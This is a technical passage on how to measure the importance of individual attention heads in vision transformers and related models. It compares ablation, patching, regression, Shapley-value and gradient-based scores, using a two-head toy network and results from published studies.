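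In the example network, the choice of replacement can reverse the sign of a head's score. Suppose head A writes 1 on the average image, so that head B writes 2 on average. Replacing A's output with 1 still doesn't change the logit, because B compensates for whatever A writes. Replacing B's output with 2 gives a logit of 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, so B scores −1, compared with +1 under zero ablation. The score is negative because B adds less to the logit on this image than it does on average.

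A further check separates the effect of losing a unit's content from the effect of changing the residual stream at all. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, replaced the output of one layer at a time with its mean, which shifts the residual stream by a vector. They then shifted the stream by the same vector with its entries shuffled. The shuffled vector has the same length and is added at the same place, but it is unrelated to what the layer computed. If it does as much damage as the original shift, the ablation score reflects how fragile the network is at that point.

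On all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the shuffled version lowered accuracy nearly as much as real removal in MambaVision, which mixes attention with another kind of layer. Real removal lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 percentage points more than the shuffled version in DeiT-Small, a plain ViT, and by up to 1.0 point more in Swin-T. So removal does measure content in at least some layers of an ordinary ViT. These tests removed whole attention layers, but the same control would work for a single head.

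### Putting a head back

Activation patching, the technique that Janiak and colleagues used to check direct shares, copies a unit's output from one run into another. Copying from another image into the run on the original image is simply resampling. Many studies copy in the opposite direction:

1. Run the network on the clean image and store every head's output.
2. Run it on a corrupted version, for example with the dog masked out, and record the lower logit.
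3. Run the corrupted version again with one head's stored clean output inserted, and measure how much of the lost logit returns.

Removing a head tests whether the prediction needs it when everything else works, while patching tests whether restoring the head can recover the prediction when everything else has failed. The two tests can give opposite results. If two heads both detect the dog and either one is enough for the answer, removing one leaves the prediction unchanged, but restoring one recovers it. If the answer requires both heads, the prediction fails when either one is removed, and restoring only one doesn't recover it.

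Suppose that on a corrupted image the example network's input supplies 0 and head A writes 0. Head B then writes 3, so the logit is 3, compared with 4 on the clean image. Inserting A's clean output of 2 makes B write 1, so the logit stays at 3. Inserting B's clean output of 1 instead lowers the logit to 1. B wrote little on the clean image because A wrote a lot, but on the corrupted image A writes 0.

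*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) applied both tests to individual heads of a transformer for tabular data. On both tests, two heads had their largest effects in layers 12 and 13, so they were necessary and could restore the answer. In the first layer, two heads concentrated their attention about equally, but only one had a large effect when removed.

The result also depends on how the input is corrupted. Li and Janson point out that patching works well on text when the two prompts differ in only a few words, and that such pairs may be impossible to make for some tasks. Matched pairs are even harder to make from photographs, because turning a dog into a wolf changes many image patches, and masking the dog leaves a grey shape that may never have appeared in the training data.

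### Removing single heads from image classifiers

Li and colleagues gave an early account of single-head removal in ViTs. They set a head's whole attention matrix to zero, which makes its output zero, and did this for each of the 144 heads in a model with 12 layers. The images were 1,000 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes, the ten that the model predicted best and the ten it predicted worst. They scored every removal in four ways, two at the output of the model and two at the output of the head's own attention layer:

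| Score | What it compares before and after removal |
|---|---|
| Probability | The probability of the true class |
| Divergence | The full set of class probabilities, by Jensen–Shannon divergence |
| Class-token distance | The layer's output for the class token, by cosine distance |
| Patch distance | The layer's output for each patch token, by cosine distance, then averaged |

Only the first measure can be negative. A negative value means that the model gave the true class a higher probability without the head. For one photograph labelled "sunglass", the model also gave "jersey" a high probability. Removing head 9 of the last layer, where the class token attended to the face, greatly lowered the probability of "sunglass". Removing head 10, where it attended to the jersey, raised the probability of "sunglass".

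Probabilities compress large effects. With two classes, removing a head that adds 2 to the logit difference lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.12 on an uncertain image, but only from 0.999 to 0.993 on an easy one. This is one reason to score removals in logits. Kousar and Zia instead record the rank of the true class, which stays the same if the network only becomes more or less confident.

On average over the images, heads 4 and 9 of the first layer (layer 0, counting from zero) stood out on both output scores. To find out why, Li and colleagues removed only parts of the attention matrix. For a photograph of a macaw, head 4 mattered because of attention among patches, where each patch attends mainly to itself, and head 9 because of the class token's attention to itself.

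Head 9 may well be a real case of the constant output described above. In the first layer, the class token has not yet received anything from the image, so its value vector is the same for every photograph. A head in which it attends almost only to itself must then write nearly the same vector to it each time. Zero ablation, the only kind that Li and colleagues used, would make such a head look essential. Replacing its output with the class token's own average would change very little. (An average over all tokens, which Kousar and Zia used, would not have this effect, because it mixes the class token with the patches.)

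The output scores and the layer scores often disagreed. Removing head 4 of layer 1 barely changed the final predictions, but it strongly changed the layer's output for the patches on nearly every image. In this head, each patch attends to the patch directly above it. Head 3 of layer 2 does much the same, and Li and colleagues conclude that later heads like this one hide the earlier head's importance.

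That explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by removing both heads. The cosine distance compares the attention layer's output before the skip connection adds the rest of the residual stream, so a simpler possibility is that a large change of direction in a short output vector hardly alters the sum that later layers read. Those layers may also make little use of the part that changed.

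One of the experts who tried Li and colleagues' software first assumed that only the three highest-scoring heads mattered for the macaw. Li and colleagues call this misleading, because a head may be important only once another head is missing.

### Removing single heads from CLIP

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, looked for heads that make a model worse. They used Chinese-CLIP, a version of CLIP trained on Chinese captions, whose ViT-Base image encoder has 144 heads. The task was to find the right image for a caption. They measured mean recall, which is the average of how often the right image ranks first, in the top five and in the top ten. The unaltered model scored 79.9 per cent.

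Suppressing head 6 in the last layer raised the score from 79.9 to 81.1, the largest gain from any head. Suppressing head 1 in the same layer lowered it to 76.2. In the full table, 63 of the 144 heads gave a score above 79.9 when suppressed, but for 125 of the 144 the score moved by half a point or less.

The validation set has about 1,000 images, so some of these small gains will be due to chance, and the best of the 144 results probably overstates how much switching off that head helps. But suppressing all the apparently harmful heads together also improved retrieval on separate test images, so the gains are not all noise. Yang and colleagues say they switch off many heads at once in video transformers because the effects of single heads are small and therefore sensitive to noise.

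The procedure Lin and colleagues call ablation is also milder than any of the four replacements above. They multiply a head's attention to every image token by 0.1 and then rescale the weights to sum to one, which shifts attention towards the class token. The size of the shift depends on the head's original weights. If a token's weight on the class token was 0.2, it becomes 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 0.71. If it was 0.02, it becomes about 0.17, and the image tokens keep 83 per cent of the attention in their old proportions. Some heads may therefore score close to zero because the procedure hardly altered them.

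The losses are concentrated at the end of the network. Switching off any one of seven of the 12 heads in the last layer causes a loss of more than one point, compared with four of the 132 heads in earlier layers. This pattern would be expected if later heads can compensate for earlier ones, because no heads come after the last layer.

### When later units make up for a missing head

Language-model researchers call such compensation self-repair. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda's *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* measures it as the change in the logit minus the change in the removed head's direct effect. If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has compensated for the other 0.3. In the example network, head A has a direct effect of 2, and removing it leaves the logit unchanged, so self-repair is complete, at 2. For head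 B it is 0, because nothing comes after B.

McGrath and colleagues traced the source of the compensation by removing one layer and recomputing the direct effect of every later layer. In their examples, one later attention layer increased its contribution, while the others barely changed. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, lowered it less.

Earlier work had suggested that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches units off and so encourages the network to develop backups. But the model McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout. They conjecture instead that training itself occasionally breaks a component, and so favours networks that can work without it.

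Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, so Rushing and Nanda repeated the measurement with single heads in several families of models, on ordinary text. They again found self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from one word to the next, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the logit rose when the head was removed.

Part of the repair came from the change in normalisation scale described in the previous section, and the size of this change depends on what replaces the head's output. For one late head in a small model, on the words where its direct effect was largest, the scale shrank in 91 per cent of cases with resampling, 99 per cent with the mean and every case with zero. Rushing and Nanda therefore recommend either avoiding zero ablation or freezing the normalisation scale.

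Another part of the self-repair comes from later units that partly cancel a head's output, like the eraser in McGrath and colleagues' toy model. Removing the head also removes this cancellation. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found this behaviour in GPT-2 Small. When three heads that supply the right name were removed, two heads that suppress words already favoured by earlier heads accounted for 39 per cent of the self-repair.

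Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) disagree in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that removing a unit tests the later unit at only one altered setting, which can't distinguish a backup that switches on after damage from a unit that was always counteracting the earlier one. So they took pairs of true and false statements, found the one or two neurons that carried about half of the model's verdict, and moved these neurons' activations in steps from their values on one statement to their values on the other.

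Ahmad and colleagues found that the contributions of 68 of the 81 later directions they examined changed roughly linearly with the signal, and 52 of them moved against it. A spare would instead do nothing until the signal became weak enough, then switch on. They chose directions that write words for truth or falsity and studied only one task, the verdict, so the result doesn't show that all self-repair works this way. It does show that much of what looks like a spare switching on can be ordinary behaviour.

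Head B in the example network is a counterweight of this kind because its output, 3 − a, is linear in a, so any change in A's output leaves the logit at 4. Removing A completely would not distinguish this network from one in which B is a spare that writes 1 until A's output is zero and 3 afterwards, because the logit stays at 4 in both. Halving A's output would distinguish them, because it lowers the logit from 4 to 3 only in the network with the spare.

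### How much of this holds for vision transformers

The direct measurements of self-repair described above all come from language models. The evidence for single heads in ViTs is indirect. Li and colleagues inferred compensation from similar attention patterns, and Gandelsman and colleagues inferred it from MLP neurons in CLIP whose removal did less damage when later layers could recompute. Compensation could also explain why the losses in Chinese-CLIP are concentrated in the last layer, but so could the last layer contributing more to the output than the others, as direct effects in CLIP suggest. Kousar and Zia found that removing many layers of MambaVision together caused a loss several times the sum of the losses from removing each one alone, which suggests compensation between layers rather than between heads.

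ViTs may not behave like language models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven families of language models, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer wrote. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of ViTs by Jiang and colleagues, which found positive similarity between layers. If cancellation is rarer in ViTs, removing a head disrupts less of it.

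However, GPT-2 is one of the two families in which Patrawala and colleagues found no such reversal, and researchers first described self-repair in GPT-2 Small. Positive similarity between layers therefore does not rule out self-repair in ViTs. A direct test would be to remove one head from a ViT, let the later layers recompute, and compare the fall in the logit with the head's direct effect on the same image.

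## Switching off many heads together

Removing heads one at a time underestimates the effect of heads that can compensate for each other. In the example network, removing head A alone doesn't change the logit, and removing head B alone lowers it by 1. These losses add up to 1, but removing both heads lowers the logit by 3, from 4 to the 1 that the input supplies, because B can make up for A only while B is on.

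Heads that depend on each other cause the opposite error. If two heads add 2 to a logit when both are on and nothing otherwise, removing either one lowers the logit by 2. Their scores then sum to 4, twice what the pair contributes.

Removing sets of heads can reveal both kinds of dependence, but there are too many to try them all. ViT-Base has 10,296 pairs of heads, 487,344 triples, and 2¹⁴⁴ (about 2 × 10⁴³) sets in total. Most methods therefore remove only a sample of sets and condense the results into one number per head.

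### Predicting the effect of random removals

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, fit a linear model to the effects of random removals. They call the method COAR, for component attribution via regression, where a component is any part of the network that one can switch off. For one image it works as follows:

1. Switch off a random set containing a fixed fraction α of the components, run the network and record its output.
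2. Repeat this many times with new random sets.
3. Fit a linear model, output ≈ b + Σ_i w_i x_i, where x_i is 1 if component i is on and 0 if it is off.
4. Draw further random sets and measure the correlation between the linear model's predictions and the network's real outputs.

The coefficient w_i is the component's score. The output is usually the correct-class margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. The margin is positive when the network classifies the image correctly and negative when it doesn't.

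Shah and colleagues drew 200,000 sets of components from a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, each containing 5 per cent of the components, and switched off one set at a time by setting its weights to zero. Each component was a single row of a weight matrix, which computes one number in a layer's output. There were 82,944 components in all, with 6,912 in each block: 2,304 for the heads' queries, keys and values, 768 in the output matrix and 3,840 in the MLP.

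A head therefore has 192 rows, about ten of which are off in a typical trial. Almost certainly, none of the 200,000 sets removed an entire head. The sum of the scores of a head's rows would predict the effect of removing the head only if the linear model held for removals far more concentrated than those in the sample.

Shah and colleagues compared COAR with four other ways of estimating the coefficients. Leave-one-out removes each component alone, a second method estimates the same effect from a gradient, and the other two adapt integrated gradients to internal units. COAR predicted the effects of unseen removals better than all four on the ImageNet ViT and two convolutional networks. On one of the convolutional networks, a ResNet-50 with 5 per cent of its components off, the correlation was 0.65 for COAR and 0.34 for leave-one-out, the best alternative. COAR also reached 0.65 on a ViT trained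 on the small images of CIFAR-10, and nearly 0.7 on CLIP's ViT-B/16 with 3 per cent of its components off.

So the effects of removing components one at a time poorly predict the effect of removing many together. The linear model predicts it better, but a correlation of 0.65 means it accounts for only about 42 per cent of the variation between removals.

CLIP often misclassifies a photograph of a household object with a word such as "taxi" on it. Shah and colleagues scored CLIP's components on images with and without added text. They then set to zero the 300 components that most lowered the margin on images with text compared with those without. Accuracy on other images with added text rose from 51 to 89 per cent, and accuracy on images without it did not fall.

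The main drawback is that the method needs up to 200,000 forward passes per image. Fewer may be enough, since using a fifth of the sets on a CIFAR-10 network lowered the correlation only from 0.7 to 0.65. A regression on 144 heads would also have far fewer coefficients than one on 82,944 rows.

### What the linear model does with two dependent heads

If all four on/off patterns of the example network are equally common, the regression gives w_A = 1, w_B = 2 and b = 1.5:

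| Heads on | Logit | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1.5 |
| A only | 3 | 2.5 |
| B only | 4 | 3.5 |
| Both | 4 | 4.5 |

The correlation between the last two columns is 0.91, although every prediction is wrong by 0.5. The predictions are too high when both heads are on or both are off, and too low when only one is on, because the model has no term for the influence of A on B. A high correlation therefore doesn't rule out strong dependence between heads.

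The coefficients also depend on how many heads are off at a time. If each head is off with probability p, independently of the other, the fit gives w_A = 2p and w_B = 1 + 2p. As p approaches 0, these approach 0 and 1, the scores from removing one head at a time. As p approaches 1, they approach 2 and 3, the amounts each head adds when it is the only one on.

Shah and colleagues found a similar dependence in real networks. For scores fitted on a ResNet-18 with 10 per cent of its components switched off, the correlation was 0.74 on new sets of the same size, 0.70 with 12.5 per cent off and 0.68 with 15 per cent off. Scores fitted at different fractions are therefore not strictly comparable.

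Drawing only sets of one size also means that the data determine only the differences between coefficients. The number of components that are on never changes, so adding the same constant to every w_i and lowering b to match changes no prediction. In the example, sets with exactly one head off give logits of 3 and 4, which shows that B's coefficient is 1 higher than A's but does not determine either value. The zero point then depends on the fitting procedure, for instance on whether it favours small coefficients, so the sign of a score near zero means little.

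### The same regression on whole heads

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) adapted COAR to attention heads in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*. They studied models that answer questions about an image by passing its tokens to a language model, and they scored heads in the language model, not in a ViT. To switch a head off, they replaced the keys and values of the image tokens with averages. The head could then still carry information between words, but not from the image to the text.

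They tested ten models on naming the main object in a photograph, giving each model 200 photographs that it had labelled correctly. They rescaled the right answer's logit so that it was 0 with every head off and 1 with every head on.

Removing heads one at a time revealed little. In 80 per cent of cases in LLaVA-1.5-7B, no head accounted for more than 5 per cent of the logit difference. The linear model fitted to the results of removing many heads together predicted the logit with an average correlation above 0.88 in all ten models. These correlations are higher than those for weight rows, but the networks, units and outputs all differ.

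Kim and colleagues then tested the ranking of heads in two ways. They started with all heads off and switched them on from the top of the ranking until the rescaled logit exceeded 0.8. They also started with all heads on and switched them off in the same order until the rescaled logit fell below 0.2. Both tests took fewer heads with the regression's ranking than with a random order or with rankings by single removal or by attention to the image.

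The coefficients did not correlate significantly with how strongly the heads attended to the image. In the LLaVA models, heads in early layers attended strongly to the image but contributed little to the answer.

Destroying the answer took many more heads than restoring it, and the gap grew with the size of the model. The example network shows how redundancy causes this. On the rescaled logit, head A alone gives 0.67 and head B alone gives 1. Switching on B is enough to pass 0.8, but getting below 0.2 requires switching off both heads. A short list of heads that can produce an answer therefore omits other heads that contribute to it.

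The pattern of coefficients was stable across wordings of the question, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.91 between prompts. It was also similar for photographs of the same object, even when the object's size and position differed. Which heads matter therefore seems to depend more on what the object is than on how the picture looks, at least for this task.

### Ranking heads by their average loss

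A simpler summary of random removals is the average damage over all the sets that contained a given head. In *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (2024), Kowal and colleagues masked heads jointly to rank them and choose which to prune. Yang and colleagues used random joint removal for their head scores in V-JEPA and three other video transformers. They ran 3,000 trials per model on each of two tasks, recognising actions and recognising activities with musical or other instruments, and each time replaced the outputs of 96 of the 384 heads with their averages. If D(S) is the drop in accuracy after removing the set S, the importance of head h is

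I(h) = average of D(S) over all trials in which S contains h

Each head is in about 750 of the 3,000 sets. Each drop also reflects the loss of the 95 other heads in the set, but these differ from trial to trial, so their influence averages out. With enough trials, the method ranks heads in the same order as a linear regression on the same data.

The ranking from the action task was a good guide to which heads can be removed from V-JEPA. When Yang and colleagues removed heads starting with the lowest-ranked, accuracy on four video tasks hardly changed until about half were gone. Removing the top quarter lowered accuracy by 34.3 points on the action task and 30.6 points on the instrument task. But the rankings from the two tasks agreed only partly, with a rank correlation of 0.61 in V-JEPA and 0.17 in VideoMAE V2.

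However, a different quarter of the heads mattered more. When Yang and colleagues removed the 96 heads that attend over the shortest distances within a frame, accuracy on the action task fell by 43.6 points. Many of these heads did not rank near the top, so the ranking underestimated their combined effect.

The random choice of sets can explain this. A random set of 96 heads contains about 24 of the 96 most local ones, so switching it off leaves about 72 to do similar work. The average therefore covers networks that still have most of their local heads, and it is weak evidence about a network that has none.

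In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues kept only half of all heads on. A small change to the central patch affected distant patches in late layers more strongly when the more local half was on than when the less local half was, even though each local head passes information only a short way. They also replaced the removed heads' attention weights with fixed ones that depended only on the distance and direction between patches. This recovered 56 per cent of the loss from removing the local heads, compared with 27 per cent for the top-ranked quarter. These results indicate that much of what the local heads provide is a fixed kind of averaging over neighbouring patches, which many heads can share.

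These scores describe what a set of features is useful for, not how the network reached a particular prediction. Yang and colleagues trained a new linear classifier on the network's output after each removal, so a head gets a low score if the same information is available elsewhere. COAR, by contrast, scores one fixed network on one image.

### Shapley values

Both the regression and the average depend on the fraction of heads removed. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members, avoids choosing a fraction by averaging over all of them. Write v(S) for the logit when only the heads in S are on. For a network with n heads, the Shapley value of head h is

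φ_h = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {h}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain h. The second bracket is what h adds when the heads in S are already on. The weight in the first bracket is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the heads in S come before h. The Shapley value is therefore the average amount the logit changes when h is switched on, over all orders in which one could switch on the heads.

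The example has only two orders:

| Order | Logit along the way | Head A adds | Head B adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1, 3, 4 | 2 | 1 |
| B, then A | 1, 4, 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Average | | 1 | 2 |

Head A gets 1 and head B gets 2, the reverse of their direct shares. A writes 2 in the intact network, but switching it on when B is already on makes B write 2 less, so the total doesn't change. B writes 1 in the intact network but would write 3 without A, and the average includes both amounts.

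The two Shapley values add up to 3, the difference between the logit with all heads on and the logit with all heads off. Shapley values add up to this difference in any network. The scores from single removals, 0 and 1, add up to only 1 here, which leaves 2 of the 3 unexplained. The Shapley values are also the averages of the regression coefficients 2p and 1 + 2p as p goes from 0 to 1.

The rule's result still depends on what replaces the output of a head that is switched off, as much as it does for single heads. Replacing the outputs of A and B with their averages, 1 and 2, instead of zeros would give Shapley values of 0.5 and −0.5.

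An exact calculation for ViT-Base would require the logit for all 2¹⁴⁴ sets. In practice one samples orders:

1. Switch all heads off and draw a random order.
2. Switch the heads on one by one in that order, recording the logit each time.
3. Credit each head with the change in the logit when it was switched on.
4. Repeat with new orders and average each head's credits.

One order takes 145 forward passes. The first and last are the same in every order, so 1,000 orders take 143,002 passes for one image. The standard error of a head's value is the standard deviation of its credits divided by the square root of the number of orders. If a head's credits have a standard deviation of 1, the error after 1,000 orders is about 0.03. This is large relative to the average value if the values of all 144 heads add up to 10, because the average is then only 0.07. Sampling can therefore identify the few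 heads with the largest values using far fewer orders than it needs to rank the rest.

Another difficulty is that a head is equally likely to come at any point in the order, so about half of its credits come from networks with most heads off. Shah and colleagues found that switching off 15 per cent of a ViT's weight rows did not significantly reduce its accuracy, but a ViT with 90 per cent of its heads off may not recognise anything. What a head adds to such a network counts as much towards its Shapley value as what it adds to a nearly intact one. This is a reason to switch off only a moderate number of heads when studying what a trained network relies on, even though the resulting scores no longer add up to the whole.

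### What one number per head leaves out

Suppose head A always added 1 to the logit and head B always added 2, whatever the other did. The logit would be 2 with A alone, 3 with B alone and 4 with both. The Shapley values and regression coefficients would still be 1 and 2. These single scores per head therefore can't distinguish this network from the original example, even though removing A would lower the logit by 1 here and changes nothing there.

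A score for each set of heads can. The Harsanyi dividend of a set is what the set adds beyond the dividends of all the smaller sets inside it. With logits measured from the value with all heads off, the dividends in the original example are:

- head A: 3 − 1 = 2
- head B: 4 − 1 = 3
- the pair: (4 − 1) − 2 − 3 = −2

The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the members of its set, so A gets 2 − 1 = 1 and B gets 3 − 1 = 2. In the network without dependence, the pair's dividend is zero.

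*Cooperative or Competitive?* (Qu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used Harsanyi dividends to study heads in large language models. Large positive dividends were rare, so most combinations of heads did not cooperate in this sense. Some combinations had negative dividends, which Qu and colleagues interpret as implicit competition. But a dividend can be negative without either head harming the prediction. In the example, the pair's dividend is −2 because both heads can supply the same part of the logit, so redundancy may be a better word than competition.

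Each set of heads has its own dividend, so a real ViT has too many to compute them all, but testing pairs in the otherwise intact network is feasible. The test takes the loss from removing both heads together and subtracts the sum of the losses from removing each one separately. In the example this gives 3 − (0 + 1) = 2, and a positive result indicates that the heads compensate for each other. Testing all pairs in ViT-Base would take 10,441 forward passes per image, including the single removals and the clean run, far fewer than COAR used on weight rows. Testing pairs can still miss a group, such as the local heads in V-JEPA, if the damage appears only when many of its heads are removed.

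### Learning which heads to switch off

*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) searches for sets of heads with gradient descent instead of sampling them. It multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, keeps the network's weights fixed, and adjusts the gates to make the right answers more probable.

A gate that ends up near 1 is ambiguous. The head may be necessary, or closing its gate may simply make no difference. Nam and colleagues therefore fit the gates twice from a shared starting point, with a small extra term in the loss that pushes all gates towards 1 the first time and towards 0 the second time. If G⁺ and G⁻ are a head's gate values after the two fits, its role follows from how it responds to the push:

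| Role | G⁺ | G⁻ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | G⁻ |
| Interfering | Low | Low | 1 − G⁺ |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) |

With gates g_A and g_B, the logit of the example network is 1 + 2g_A + g_B(3 − 2g_A). Opening B's gate always raises the logit, so g_B goes to 1 in both fits. The logit is then 4 whatever the value of g_A, so A's gate follows the push. B is therefore classified as facilitating and A as irrelevant. The label "irrelevant" is correct for A as long as B is on, but it does not mean that A is useless, because A raises the logit from 1 to 3 when B is off.

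The method has only one parameter per head, and fitting takes minutes even for models with billions of weights. Nam and colleagues tested it on four Llama 3 language models with tasks in mathematics, syntax and common sense. One could use it on a ViT by fitting the gates to the probability of the correct class, but their results don't show how its heads would divide into the three roles.

On the syntax and common-sense tasks, 63.0 and 64.6 per cent of heads had an irrelevance score of at least 0.5, and about a quarter had a facilitation score that high. In mathematics, 52.6 per cent were facilitating. To check the labels, Nam and colleagues opened and closed the gates of the highest-scoring heads. As expected, the probability of the right answer fell when they closed the gates of facilitating heads, rose when they closed those of interfering heads, and hardly changed for irrelevant heads.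 They kept the network's other gates at their G⁺ values, so the check confirms the labels in the setting that produced them.

The labels were much less stable across settings. Over ten runs with different random seeds, 84.0 per cent of heads counted as facilitating or interfering at least once. On the syntax task, at most 1.5 per cent of heads in any of the models were facilitating in all ten runs, although around 70 per cent were in at least one. The labels were more consistent on mathematics, where between 18.3 and 38.3 per cent of heads were facilitating in every run. On each task, hardly any head interfered in every run.

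Redundancy would produce this instability. If either of two heads is enough for the task, a fit that pushes gates towards 0 can keep one at random and close the other. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sets of heads that are each sufficient and overlap little. A role found in a single run therefore applies to a head as part of one such set, and finding all the heads that can contribute takes many runs.

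### Expert, collaborating, interfering and redundant heads

*Discovering Attention Head Interactions in Vision Transformers* (Lu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four relations between heads. Expert heads respond strongly to the parts of the image that matter for the task, such as letters or the outline of an object. Collaborating heads attend to complementary parts, for example one group to a dog's ears and another to its eyes. Interfering heads attend to backgrounds such as grass or trees, and redundant heads attend to much the same regions as other heads. Most of the examples come from OpenCLIP models, but Lu and colleagues also found all four relations in DeiT and Swin.

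They tested interfering heads on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. A model that relies on the background will often misclassify a waterbird on land. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background. Without any training on the dataset, OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 scored 47.04 per cent. Removing the interfering heads raised worst-group accuracy to 60.12 per cent and average accuracy from 76.60 to 83.32 per cent.

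Removing random heads instead gave a mean worst-group accuracy of 49.90 per cent over five trials, with a standard deviation of 2.47 points, and left average accuracy about the same. The improvement from removing the interfering heads is much larger than random removal would explain, which is good evidence that these heads, as a set, push the model towards wrong answers on this dataset.

The gain from removing the heads together is weaker evidence that they interact. If each head independently added some evidence from the background to the wrong class, removing them all would produce the same kind of gain. Distinguishing interaction from independent effects would require comparing the change in the margin from removing the whole set with the sum of the changes from removing each head alone.

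The evidence for redundant heads is less direct. Lu and colleagues show that removing these heads barely changes the model's attention maps, while removing the same number of randomly chosen heads visibly distorts them. Attention maps don't show what a head adds to the model's internal representation, so similar maps do not establish that one head could replace another in the prediction.

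## Gradient and relevance scores for heads

Sampling sets of heads can take thousands of forward passes per image. Gradient methods can score every head after one forward and one backward pass, because the backward pass computes how fast the logit changes with each activation in the network. These scores are less accurate, since a gradient describes the effect of small changes and switching off a head is usually a large change.

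### Gradient times activation

Write z for all the numbers a head returns on an image, before the output matrix W_O. In ViT-Base these are 64 numbers for each of 197 tokens, or 12,608. Let f(z) be the logit when the head returns z and all later layers recompute. A first-order Taylor expansion around the head's actual output estimates the loss from setting it to zero:

f(z) − f(0) ≈ Σ_n Σ_j z_nj ∂f/∂z_nj

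where n runs over tokens and j over the head's 64 entries. The right-hand side is called gradient times activation. It estimates the total effect of zero ablation, because the derivative includes everything that later heads and MLPs do in response.

In the example network, a small increase in head A's output raises the logit directly but lowers head B's output by the same amount. These effects cancel, so the slope for A is 0 and A scores 2 × 0 = 0. The slope for B is 1, so B scores 1 × 1 = 1. Both scores match zero ablation exactly because the logit is linear in each head's output.

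*Head-CRP*, an undated and unsigned set of slides about software for scoring ViT heads, gives this method as the default. The slides are best treated as a working note. They state that the scores add up to approximately the logit with all heads on minus the logit with all heads off. In the example, that difference is 3, but the scores add up to only 1, as do the scores from removing heads one at a time.

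Gradient scores for heads go back to work on language models by Michel, Levy and Neubig in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019). They multiplied each head's output z by a mask, equal to 1 when the head is on, and differentiated the training loss L with respect to the mask. By the chain rule, this derivative is z · ∂L/∂z. A head's score is the average absolute value of the derivative over a dataset. *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data* (2026) uses the same formula.

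The absolute value keeps positive and negative effects on different examples from cancelling, but it hides whether a head helps or harms. Using the loss instead of the logit gives little weight to confident predictions, as using probabilities does. When the true-class probability is 0.999, the derivative of the usual cross-entropy loss with respect to any logit is at most 0.001 in size.

The scores also apply only to the network with its current set of heads. Removing one head changes the gradients of the others. In the example, removing B raises A's score from 0 to 2. *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) therefore recomputes its gradient scores after every removal.

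### Where the slope gives the wrong answer

Suppose head B is a backup for head A, whose output is a. B writes 1 when a is at least 1, and 3 − 2a when a is below 1. Near a = 2, B's output stays constant, so the logit's slope with respect to a is 1 and gradient times activation gives A a score of 2. This score doesn't account for the backup, since removing A makes B write 3 and the logit stays at 4.

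Softmax causes a similar error inside attention. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that a small attention weight α becomes large only after the score behind it rises by about log(1/α), which is about 6.9 for a weight of 0.001. Softmax's slope at the starting point is close to zero, so a first-order estimate barely captures what would happen if the head began to attend to that token.

The same approximation works for replacements other than zero. If z̃ is the head's output on another image, the estimated drop in f is (z − z̃) · ∂f/∂z, which takes two forward passes and one backward pass to compute for all heads. Researchers call this attribution patching. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) used it on a vision-language model and found a few heads with high scores for spatial relations such as "on top of". The top-ranked heads attended to relevant regions, unlike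 the bottom-ranked ones, which makes the ranking plausible but not necessarily faithful.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) traces the error to the second-order term of the Taylor expansion and corrects for it by estimating that term. On the task of choosing the correct name from two, its theory predicts large errors for the language model Pythia-410M and small ones for GPT-2, so the reliability of the first-order score depends on the model as well as the task. The correction takes two backward passes per head. ViT-Base has 144 heads, so it would need 288 backward passes, which is more work than the 145 forward passes needed to compute each head's effect exactly by removing it.

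### Integrated gradients and the choice of path

Integrated gradients works for heads as it does for pixels. If a head's output grows from zero to z, its score is z times the average slope along the way:

z · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂z(αz) dα

The method's main advantage is completeness, which means that the scores of everything that varies along the path add up exactly to the change in the logit from start to end. For the spare above, the slope is −1 while A's output grows from 0 to 1 and +1 while it grows from 1 to 2. The average slope is 0, so A correctly scores 0.

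However, if only one head varies and later layers are recomputed, completeness makes the head's score equal to f(z) − f(0). This is the drop in f from zero-ablating the head, which one extra forward pass would measure. Integrating over one head is useful mainly for dividing that drop among the head's tokens or entries.

Varying all heads together gives scores for the whole network at once, but requires a choice about how later heads behave along the path. *Head-CRP* stores every head's output from a normal run, multiplies all of them by α, and inserts them as fixed inputs, so later heads do not recompute. In the example, the logit is then 1 + 2α + α, so A scores 2 and B scores 1, the same as their direct shares.

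In a real ViT the scores would differ somewhat from direct shares, because the MLPs and normalisations still recompute their outputs. A head's score includes its effect through later MLPs but not through later heads. At α = 0 the class token receives nothing from the image, so the starting logit is the same for every image.

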